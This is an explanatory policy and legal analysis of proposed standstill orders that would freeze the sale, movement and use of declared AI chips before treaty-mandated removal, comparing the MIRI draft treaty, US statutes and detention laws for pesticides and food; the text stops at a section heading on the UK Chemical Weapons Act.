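# Interim standstill orders for declared AI chips: freezing use and transfer before removal

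## The period between declaring AI chips and removing them

A standstill order for AI chips is a temporary legal command that forbids the holder of declared chips to sell them, move them or, in stricter forms, run them until the state removes or releases them. The holder is whoever possesses the chips, often the owner but sometimes a tenant, a lender or the operator of the data centre. No such order was in force in December 2026, nor was any treaty that would call for one. The idea addresses a gap in proposals for international agreements to halt dangerous AI development. Under those proposals, owners report their chips to the state, and at least one proposal then has many of the chips moved into facilities that inspectors can watch. Between the report and the move, the chips stay in private hands, and the holder can sell them, hide them or keep them running.

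AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, are specialised processors. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, developers run them in large fleets for research, for training new models and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip.

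Treaty drafters focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI, such as code that anyone can copy, are hard to police. Chips are physical and expensive, they come from few suppliers, and frontier training takes thousands of them at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty on this basis. According to MIRI's *Summary* of that draft, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them using machines that only ASML makes.

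With a standstill included, such a treaty would have four steps. First, the owner makes a declaration, a formal report to the state of which chips it holds and where. Second, a standstill order keeps the declared chips in place. Third, in removal, the chips are physically taken from the owner's site to a monitored facility or to be destroyed. Fourth, the chips that were not destroyed are used again under inspection, only for purposes the treaty allows. Gathering a country's chips into a small number of declared, monitored facilities is called consolidation.

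*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which only the MIRI draft includes consolidation. The others rely on inspectors, registries, licences for developers and controls built into the hardware. But most of the eight include some register of where chips are, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter any such regime through declarations when a country joins. The question of what holders may do with their chips after declaring them therefore applies to more than one draft.

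None of this has been implemented. An April survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), places international proposals for controlling computing power at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. In late September, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, which is much less than a chip treaty. Days later, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

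### What the MIRI draft requires of chips

The full treaty text comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10²³ operations.

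Article V of the draft applies those limits to hardware. It covers every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or the matching amount of memory. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if they are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or if their operator networks them to share a workload. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly at the threshold, and a third would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares that to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the rules would affect universities and start-ups as well as the largest companies, but very few private individuals.

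Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate, inventory and consolidate all its covered clusters. By the same deadline, it would file a register with the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until the agency had coordinated the certification of their destruction, which would prevent states from writing chips off and repairing them later.

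Two further rules affect the waiting period. States must give the agency at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and the agency must approve the transfer before it goes ahead. States also may not break up, conceal or reassign chips so that a cluster falls below the 16-unit threshold. The transfer rule is fairly lenient, since Article VI presumes approval for sales within and between member states. A standstill order would reverse that presumption, so that no chips could be moved without a licence, meaning written permission to do what the order otherwise forbids.

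Consolidation would relocate only some chips and does not require state ownership. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay in place under their current owners and become monitored facilities once they have cameras, tamper-evident equipment and physical security. They could continue running existing models. Clusters under 1,000 H100-equivalents are to be moved into larger sites, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. For sites in between, relocation depends on whether inspectors can secure them. A freeze would therefore end at a small university cluster when the servers are taken away, and at a very large site when the monitoring works.

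Appendix D of the draft sets out a timetable by cluster size. On Day 1, inspectors begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, personnel go to the major data centres to stop anyone smuggling chips out, and all holders of covered clusters become obliged to report them. Monitoring should extend to clusters above 1,000 by Day 10 and to those above 100 by Day 100. The authorities then have until Year 2 to find clusters between 16 and 100.

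The two-year figure fits badly with Article V, which gives states 120 days to consolidate all covered clusters, including the smallest. Scher and colleagues do not reconcile the two. One reading is that 120 days is the legal deadline and two years is a forecast of how long it will take to find the last clusters. If so, they expect many small clusters to stay where they are long after the deadline.

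The drafters' notes on the companion site to the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also suggest a slower timetable, in which only sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents must be centralised and declared in the first 10 days, and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. The notes acknowledge that staging gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

### How much training fits into the gap

The draft's own figures show what a cluster could do while it waits. The time a training run takes is

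time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

where speed is the chip's peak rate in operations per second and utilisation is the share of that peak which the run achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format, and 50 per cent utilisation. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic, and the speed without it is half as high, or 1,979 trillion, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page. Assuming 50% utilisation halves it again, to about 990 trillion. Ten thousand chips then perform 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in roughly 101,000 seconds, or 1.2 days. The other rows are calculated the same way. The last column gives the date by which the draft would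 require clusters of that size to be registered.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² (monitoring starts) | Time to 10²⁴ (prohibited above) | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

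Less favourable assumptions lengthen these times but don't change the overall conclusion much. The times double at 25 per cent utilisation, and double again if the developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed. Even with both doublings, a thousand chips would take about seven weeks. The formula also treats all the chips as one well-connected machine, so a holder whose chips sit in several separate rooms would take longer.

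For clusters of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents, each registration deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its band could finish a 10²⁴-operation training run. A cluster of 1,000 needs 11.7 days and must register by Day 10, while a cluster of 100 needs 117 days and must register by Day 100. This seems deliberate, but larger clusters in the same bands can train faster. A cluster of 5,000 needs 2.3 days and can go unregistered until Day 10, and a cluster of 500 needs 23 days and can go unregistered until Day 100, so each has time for four runs. Any cluster of about 98 units or more could also reach the 10²⁴ limit before Article V's consolidation deadline of 120 days. The limit on further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ operations, and 16 chips could reach it in 73 days.

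By the drafters' account, one such run would not be very dangerous. They set the limit of 10²⁴ operations below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms, so a single run in the gap would use up some of the safety margin. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times the limit. The risk grows with the size of the site. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents left alone for 120 days could perform about 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, which is presumably why the draft requires inspectors at such sites from the first day.

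The urgency of freezing use therefore depends heavily on how much training computation a treaty allows. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three others name a figure for prohibited training, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Under a 10²⁷ limit, 10,000 chips would need more than three years to break the rule, so a few months' delay before monitoring would matter little except at the largest sites. Algorithmic progress makes a freeze more urgent, because any fixed limit becomes more permissive with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

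The case for freezing *transfers* holds whatever the limit is, because a chip that has left a declared site may be very hard to find again. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably pick out facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents because such sites need large cooling plants. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and at 100 the whole installation fits into a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but smaller sites are almost certainly harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

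Declaring also changes the holder's incentives. A company that has just reported 800 chips knows that the state intends to move them and roughly when. If it would rather sell the chips or keep them, it has the weeks before removal to act. The authorities' record of where the chips are is at its best on the day the declaration arrives.

### What the draft leaves to national law

The duties in Article V fall on states. If a cloud company sold 2,000 declared chips on Day 5 without telling anyone, it would not breach the treaty, because it is not a party to it. Its government might be in breach for failing to give 14 days' notice, even though it did not know about the sale. Appendix D places personnel at the gates of the big data centres on Day 1, but the draft contains no order for them to give the site manager and does not specify a penalty for a manager who ignores them.

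Scher and colleagues assume that governments will pass the obligations on to industry, as is normal for a treaty. They cite two American examples, the 1998 statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the amendments to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. For consolidation, they suggest eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation. But in the weeks or months before consolidation, a state would need a domestic statute, or a broad enough existing power, to order a private holder to leave the chips where they are.

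### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent

The closest treaty model for a standstill is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. A member must declare its stocks within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, then immediately give inspectors access to them. From that point, paragraph 4 of Article IV forbids it to remove any of them except to a destruction plant. The OPCW, which administers the convention, gives the full wording in *Article IV Chemical Weapons*.

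That paragraph alone would let a state move weapons until it had filed its declaration. Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex, which OPCW also publishes, sets an earlier limit by requiring the state to secure its storage sites and prevent any movement out of them "not later than when submitting its declaration". The freeze therefore starts by the time the state declares, leaving no period in which the authorities know what exists but the possessor may still move it. The MIRI draft has no equivalent rule, and a drafter of a chip standstill could copy this one almost word for word.

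The annex also allows standard maintenance, safety monitoring, physical security and preparation for destruction inside a frozen site, all monitored by the inspectorate, but prohibits replacing the chemical agent or modifying munitions. Inspectors check the inventory, using seals where needed, until the last item has gone. The stated aim is to prevent undetected removals. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes one small exception to the ban on removal, which lets a state withdraw limited amounts of the most dangerous listed chemicals for permitted purposes. Members had up to ten years to finish destruction, with extensions possible to fifteen, and the ban on movement applied throughout.

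A ban on moving chips does not stop their use, since a server in a locked room can still be training a model. In this respect a cluster is more like a chemical weapons factory than a stockpile of shells, which do nothing in storage, and the Chemical Weapons Convention treats factories more strictly. Article V requires a state to cease all activity at a production plant immediately, except the work needed to close it, and to complete the closure within 90 days. That makes it a better precedent for a freeze on use than the convention's rules for stockpiles.

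Even so, the analogy is weak at two points, one of which is lawful use. The convention's definition of a chemical weapon excludes toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes, so long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. The freeze therefore never covered an industrial firm's ordinary chemicals, and what it did cover had no legitimate market. AI chips can't be sorted this way, because the same rack can run a hospital's software in the morning and train a prohibited model at night. The MIRI draft is also meant to let permitted work continue.

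The other weak point is ownership. The convention makes each state responsible for all chemical weapons on its territory, whoever owns them, but according to the US analysis the state "probably will" own or possess them itself. A government that stops movement out of its own depots is instructing its own personnel, with no other owner to notify and nobody's lost income to consider. AI chips, however, mostly belong to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute*, and they use it to serve paying customers.

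## What current US law can freeze

Congress has never passed a law for freezing AI chips in place. A president who wanted to issue a standstill order in December 2026 would have to use a power that Congress granted for another purpose, most likely under the statutes on sanctions, military supply or exports.

Suppose a company in Ohio bought 800 H100s outright, keeps them in its own building, and runs them for itself and for American customers. Under current law, could the government stop it from selling the chips, moving them to another site, or training a model on them?

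### Sanctions law and the foreign-interest requirement

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most US sanctions. The Supreme Court explained how it works in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare a national emergency. The act then gives the president nine powers over the holding, use, transfer, transportation, import or export of property, including the powers to "block", "regulate", "prevent" and "prohibit" these activities. Orders can take the form of instructions or licences.

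The act's verbs could support a complete standstill order, but they apply only to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

Treasury's sanctions rules count interests of any kind, direct or indirect, so a fairly slight foreign interest in the chips can be enough for IEEPA to apply. A Japanese bank with a lien on the servers would probably have such an interest, as would a Gulf investment fund that co-owns them. A foreign customer with reserved capacity might. Foreign shareholders are a weaker basis, because the company owns its equipment and they do not. Manufacture in Taiwan doesn't give anyone abroad an interest once the buyer has paid. The Ohio company has no foreign links of this kind, so IEEPA would almost certainly not cover its chips. An IEEPA order could therefore freeze one cluster but not an identical one next door, and owners who expected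 an order could avoid it by refinancing with an American bank.

The emergency requirement is easier to meet. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, the oldest declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, and the government argued in *Learning Resources* that courts cannot review a declaration. But a president worried mainly about what American labs were training would still have to describe the threat as largely foreign.

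Since 2001 the act has also allowed the government to block property while it is still investigating. Treasury used this power in 2006 against KindHearts, an Ohio charity that it suspected of funding Hamas, so it can apply to an American organisation's assets in the US. Blocking property during an investigation would suit a chip standstill, in which the state has to act before inspectors have checked a declaration. But the foreign-interest requirement still applies, and in the KindHearts case the suspected link to Hamas met that requirement.

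*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows how far an IEEPA freeze can go when the property is foreign. In November 1979, days after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, President Carter froze Iranian government assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm that Iran owed about $3.4 million, sued and obtained a court order attaching Iranian property as security. In January 1981 the two governments settled the crisis, and the United States agreed to cancel such attachments, return the assets and move the claims to an international tribunal.

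The Supreme Court upheld all of this on two grounds. It found that IEEPA authorised the president to cancel the attachments and transfer the assets, partly because the freeze rules had made every attachment revocable from the start. It found that IEEPA did not authorise him to suspend the firm's lawsuit, but upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted presidents settling claims against foreign states. The case is good authority for freezing assets for 14 months during a negotiation, even when this harms Americans with claims on them, though the assets in this case belonged to Iran.

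*Learning Resources* makes it harder to stretch the act further. Six justices held that the act does not authorise the tariffs President Trump had imposed under its power to "regulate" imports. Part of their reasoning supports a freeze, because they objected that the act's list of powers does not mention tariffs, and the list does include bans on use or transfer. But the Supreme Court also said that each verb in the list covers "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and the Ohio company is neither foreign nor engaged in foreign commerce. That sentence does not settle the matter, because the justices wrote it to explain why "regulate" does not include taxing, and they declined to define the full extent of the power over imports. Government lawyers defending a domestic freeze would still have to explain why the sentence does not rule one out.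 *Dames & Moore* would give them little help, since the same opinion calls that decision "exceedingly narrow".

Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. Under the doctrine, courts expect Congress to use clear words when it delegates a power of great economic and political weight. The other three thought the doctrine unnecessary, so this part of the opinion does not bind lower courts. Even so, an order that idled the chips of the largest American cloud companies would be an obvious candidate for the doctrine.

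### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 requires no foreign link, so it comes closer to covering the Ohio company. Title I lets the president require firms to perform defence contracts ahead of their other work (the priorities power). It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence.

The government could use priority orders to keep the chips busy instead of freezing them. It would order the company's computing capacity and run approved work on it, leaving none for a prohibited training run. This would be an awkward substitute for a standstill, because the government would have to pay for the computing and find useful work for the chips in thousands of places at once.

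Allocation looks more promising. Under the Commerce Department's regulations implementing the act, allocation directives can "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities", which is probably the nearest thing in US law to a freeze on domestic use. But the conditions for using this power suit a standstill order poorly. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without causing appreciable hardship. Commerce's rules also treat allocation as a fallback for when priority orders are not enough. These conditions assume that the government wants the goods for something. Even the wartime order that closed American gold mines was meant to send miners and equipment to more useful mines.

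A standstill order has a different purpose, which is to keep the chips from disappearing or being used for dangerous work. A president could argue that the military needs the capacity, and for a few large data centres that might be true. That argument would be much harder to make for a university's 24 chips. No court has decided whether "allocate" includes "leave idle", but after *Learning Resources* a court might well read it as not doing so.

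Section 102, the act's anti-hoarding provision, would do even less. Once the president has designated a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or accumulate it to resell above the market price. The government used the section in March 2020 for masks and other medical supplies. It is meant to push goods onto the market, whereas a standstill order keeps them off it. It also wouldn't cover a company running 800 chips at full load, because that company isn't hoarding them.

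The penalties are also weak. A wilful violation of Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Ohio company's cluster is worth around $25 million at the price MIRI's drafters used, so the fine would not be a deterrent, though the prison term might deter the company's managers. IEEPA and the export-control statute both allow fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

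Title I is also temporary. Congress renewed it in 2018 until September 30, 2025, so using it in December 2026 would require a later extension, which a drafter should confirm. Section 721 of the act is permanent and lets the president block or unwind foreign acquisitions of American businesses, the power at issue in *Ralls v. CFIUS*. It could stop a foreign company, but not an American one, from buying the Ohio firm.

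The act has a better record as a basis for declarations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to require owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Biden's order shows that a president can try to use the act to obtain a register of large clusters, but ordering owners to stop using or transferring them would go further.

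### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it already cover advanced AI chips, and officials can use them quickly. But they don't cover a sale from Ohio to Texas, because the three acts they regulate all involve a foreign country. An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)" is a change of user or use within a single foreign country.

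Export law does restrict some domestic sales. A general prohibition in the regulations forbids anyone to sell, store, conceal, transport or use an item that is to be exported if they know that a violation is about to occur. The Ohio company would therefore break the law by selling its chips to a buyer it knew to be a smuggler, even before the chips reached a port. But it could legally sell them to an ordinary American buyer who resold them to a smuggler a month later. A standstill is meant to prevent that kind of resale, so a rule that depends on the seller's knowledge is a poor substitute.

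The government can restrict a single company's exports with an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice that the company now needs a licence to export something. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In August 2022, for example, one letter barred NVIDIA from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence.

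Commerce can also issue a temporary denial order, which suspends a person's export privileges for up to 180 days at a time. It must show that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation, and it can act without hearing the other side first. The procedure is a good model for a standstill order because it is fast, renewable and time-limited. But the order only bars dealings in goods that have left or will leave the United States, so the Ohio company could still train a model while under one.

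### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government tested the reach of these powers in June 2026, on AI models instead of chips. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the operative sentence, which required a licence "until further notice" before any export or transfer of the Mythos or Fable models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026), which drew on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

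According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and considered the method minor. On its face, the order applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

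The restrictions lasted 18 days. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He also wrote in the letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the controls altogether.

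Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm doubted that either was broad enough to support the letter. The regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. More fundamentally, Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress.

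In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licences. His explanation answers the question for the military-intelligence regulation but not obviously for the section on emerging technologies.

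No court resolved any of this. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case once the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, which represented the company.

The speed of the action is encouraging for a chip standstill. A single official signed a letter, and a leading product went offline worldwide the same evening, despite serious doubts about whether the letter was lawful. A company that faces 20-year criminal penalties and will have to deal with the government for years may comply first and argue later. A big cloud provider that received a chip order would probably also comply, at least for a few weeks.

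The reach of the action is a worse guide. The order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. A data-centre operator usually knows who rents its machines, and could cut off the foreign tenants and keep serving the rest. The rule about releases to foreigners inside the United States would add little, since it covers technology and source code, not chips. The June letter also did not stop any hardware. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the letter did not prevent the company from using the freed-up chips for something else. If Lutnick had sent the same letter to the Ohio company about its 800 chips, the company could have kept them running or sold them to a firm in Texas and still complied in full.

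### Why a president cannot fill the gap alone

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main obstacle for a president who claimed a power to freeze chips directly under the Constitution, as commander-in-chief or as the person responsible for foreign affairs. In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that Truman believed would cut off the supply of weapons. No statute authorised the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected such a power for labour disputes. Eight weeks after the order, the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful by six votes to three.

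Courts now mostly use the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under it, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. A domestic chip freeze would at first fall into the uncertain category. Opponents would argue that it belongs in the weakest one because Congress wrote a foreign-interest requirement into IEEPA and limited export controls to exports. They could add that the original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953.

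The government would reply that a standstill order is milder than a seizure, since the owner keeps the chips. That difference matters a great deal for compensation, but probably less for whether the president has the power to issue the order. The objection in *Youngstown* was that the president had made a rule for private companies that only Congress could make, and an order not to run one's own computers is also such a rule. *Dames & Moore* could support the order if Congress had quietly accepted the practice for decades, but presidents have no comparable history of freezing domestic computers.

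A ratified treaty might not solve the problem either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that if a treaty is not written to take effect by itself, the president cannot turn its obligations into binding domestic law; Congress must do so. Since the duties in MIRI's draft fall on countries, a US president would probably need a statute even after the Senate approved the treaty.

### What the pending proposals would add

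The bill that comes closest to dealing with hardware is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026. It would halt the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on product safety, workers and the effects of data centres on their neighbours. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define, and sites above 20 megawatts with densely powered racks or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts can power roughly 14,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including the rest of the server and the cooling.

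S. 4214 concerns the growth of data centres, so an owner could go on running the chips already installed and could sell them to another American company. The bill also covers "upgrading" existing sites, which would presumably include adding racks of new chips. That would make it harder for a large data centre to absorb chips from elsewhere. It could even hinder consolidation under a chip treaty, because the bill as written has no exception for a site that expands to receive smaller clusters.

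Its other provisions leave the same gap. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws, but it borrows the existing definition of in-country transfer, so it would not restrict sales inside the United States. The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each site's power, water, noise and finances, and could inspect and issue subpoenas. The reports would not have to include the number of chips at each site or their serial numbers.

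Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in all areas or could disempower humanity, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill had no number that day. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

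The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It does not mention installed chips. The pause would restrict them indirectly, since the Ohio company could not use its 800 H100s to develop an advanced model. The company could still use them for other work, sell them or move them to an unmarked warehouse. The government would rely on the threat of punishment after a prohibited training run, without securing the chips first.

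In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a third proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). It outlines legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside the labs, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules govern what frontier labs do with their models, so a lab could use its chips for other work while it waited. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so a general freeze on chips would conflict with the proposal's purpose.

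The table applies the Ohio test to each power and proposal.

| Power or proposal | Trigger | Acts it can bar | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, including freezes pending investigation | Declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | Sale, movement and use | Chips in which no foreigner has an interest |
| Defense Production Act, priorities and allocation | Defence need; for civilian markets, a finding of scarcity | Possibly use and sale | Built to obtain supplies, not to idle them; Title I is temporary |
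| Defense Production Act, anti-hoarding | President designates a scarce material | Excessive accumulation | Pushes goods onto the market |
| "Is informed" letter | Official finds a risk in particular exports | Export without a licence | Domestic sale, movement and use |
| Temporary denial order | Imminent export violation | Dealings in exported goods or goods for export | Domestic sale, movement and use |
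| President acting without a statute | Claimed constitutional power | Probably nothing against a private owner | *Youngstown* |
| S. 4214 (bill) | Enactment | Building and upgrading data centres; some chip exports | Running or selling installed chips |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Enactment | Developing advanced AI | Sale, movement and all other use |
| Amodei's outline | Legislation not yet drafted | Risky training by frontier labs | Sale, movement and all other use |

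## Laws that hold goods where they are

Current US law would probably not cover the Ohio company's chips, so Congress would have to create a new power. It could borrow much of the wording from existing laws that let officials order people to leave pesticides, food, weapons and factory equipment alone. Five models are worth studying: two American statutes, a British act, a Dutch order against a chipmaker and a Canadian ban on certain guns.

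Under most of these laws, an official who suspects that a particular drum, crate or shell breaks the law holds it in place while the state investigates. A treaty freeze would instead apply to owners like the Ohio company, which bought its 800 H100s lawfully and whom nobody accuses of anything. The Canadian ban is the nearest match because it is the only one of the five that has frozen a whole class of lawfully bought property in private hands.

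### Orders against suspect goods

The US pesticide statute has the shortest text. Section 136k of Title 7 of the U.S. Code lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue a written "stop sale, use, or removal" order to anyone who "owns, controls, or has custody of" a pesticide. Once that person receives the order, nobody may sell, use or remove the product except as the order allows. A single sentence covers the main acts that a strict chip standstill would bar, applies to every kind of holder, and allows for exceptions.

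The EPA can act if an inspection or tests give it reason to believe that the pesticide breaks the statute or that someone has sold it or intends to sell it unlawfully. It can also act when it has suspended the product's registration or cancelled it by a final order, even if the holder has done nothing wrong. A farmer who lawfully bought a drum in March could receive an order in June because the EPA had suspended the product in between. The freeze then follows from a decision about every drum of that product, much as a chip freeze would follow from a treaty, although the EPA's decision rests on findings about the pesticide itself.

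Section 136k sets no time limit and provides no hearing or compensation. A holder who thought the order was wrong would probably have to challenge it in federal court under general administrative law. To confiscate the goods, the government must go to court, and if it wins, anyone who stepped in to claim them pays the court costs and storage. A separate section of the act compensates some end users when the EPA suspends and then cancels a product, but otherwise the holder bears the loss.

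The penalties would be far too small for chips. Section 136j of the U.S. Code prohibits violating a stop-sale order, but the civil fine for a business is at most $5,000 per offence, before any adjustment for inflation. A producer who knowingly breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $50,000 and a year in prison.

Officials face much tighter limits when they detain food, drugs, medical devices or tobacco products. Under section 334 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, an inspector from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may detain an article they have reason to believe is adulterated or misbranded. A more senior official must approve the order, and for food that means at least the district director. Detention can last for a reasonable period of up to 20 days, or 30 if the government needs the time to bring a court case. Until it ends, only a manufacturer finishing a device or drug for shipment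 may move the goods without permission. The FDA can require the goods to be labeled as detained and can have food taken to a secure facility.

Anyone entitled to claim the goods can appeal. The FDA must then offer an informal hearing and decide within five days. A food order lapses automatically if the FDA misses that deadline, but the subsection on devices, drugs and tobacco sets no consequence for delay. For food, a confirmed order is final agency action, so the owner can go to court. The section provides no compensation for the days lost.

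Congress has also loosened the test for how much evidence the FDA needs. The original 2002 test for food required credible evidence of a threat of death or serious harm to health, according to FDA's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004). Congress replaced it with the present test in 2011.

The FDA's time limits would not suit chips. Its longest detention is 30 days, while the MIRI draft allows 120 days for consolidation. An automatic lapse is manageable when the FDA detains the contents of one warehouse, but a treaty freeze would reach every declared holder at about the same time. If a few thousand holders appealed in the first week, chips could be released simply because officials had not yet opened the files. The device rule avoids that problem because it sets a deadline without automatic release, but an owner whose appeal stalls would have to ask a court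 to step in.

Two details of the section would cause problems if Congress copied them for chips. The section bars people from moving a detained device but does not expressly bar them from using it where it is, so the same wording in a chip order would let a training run continue. It also requires the FDA to take public comments on any regulation under the section for at least 60 days, then publish the final version 30 days before it takes effect. Those 90 days would use up three-quarters of the consolidation period before the chip rules applied.

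### The UK Chemical Weapons Act

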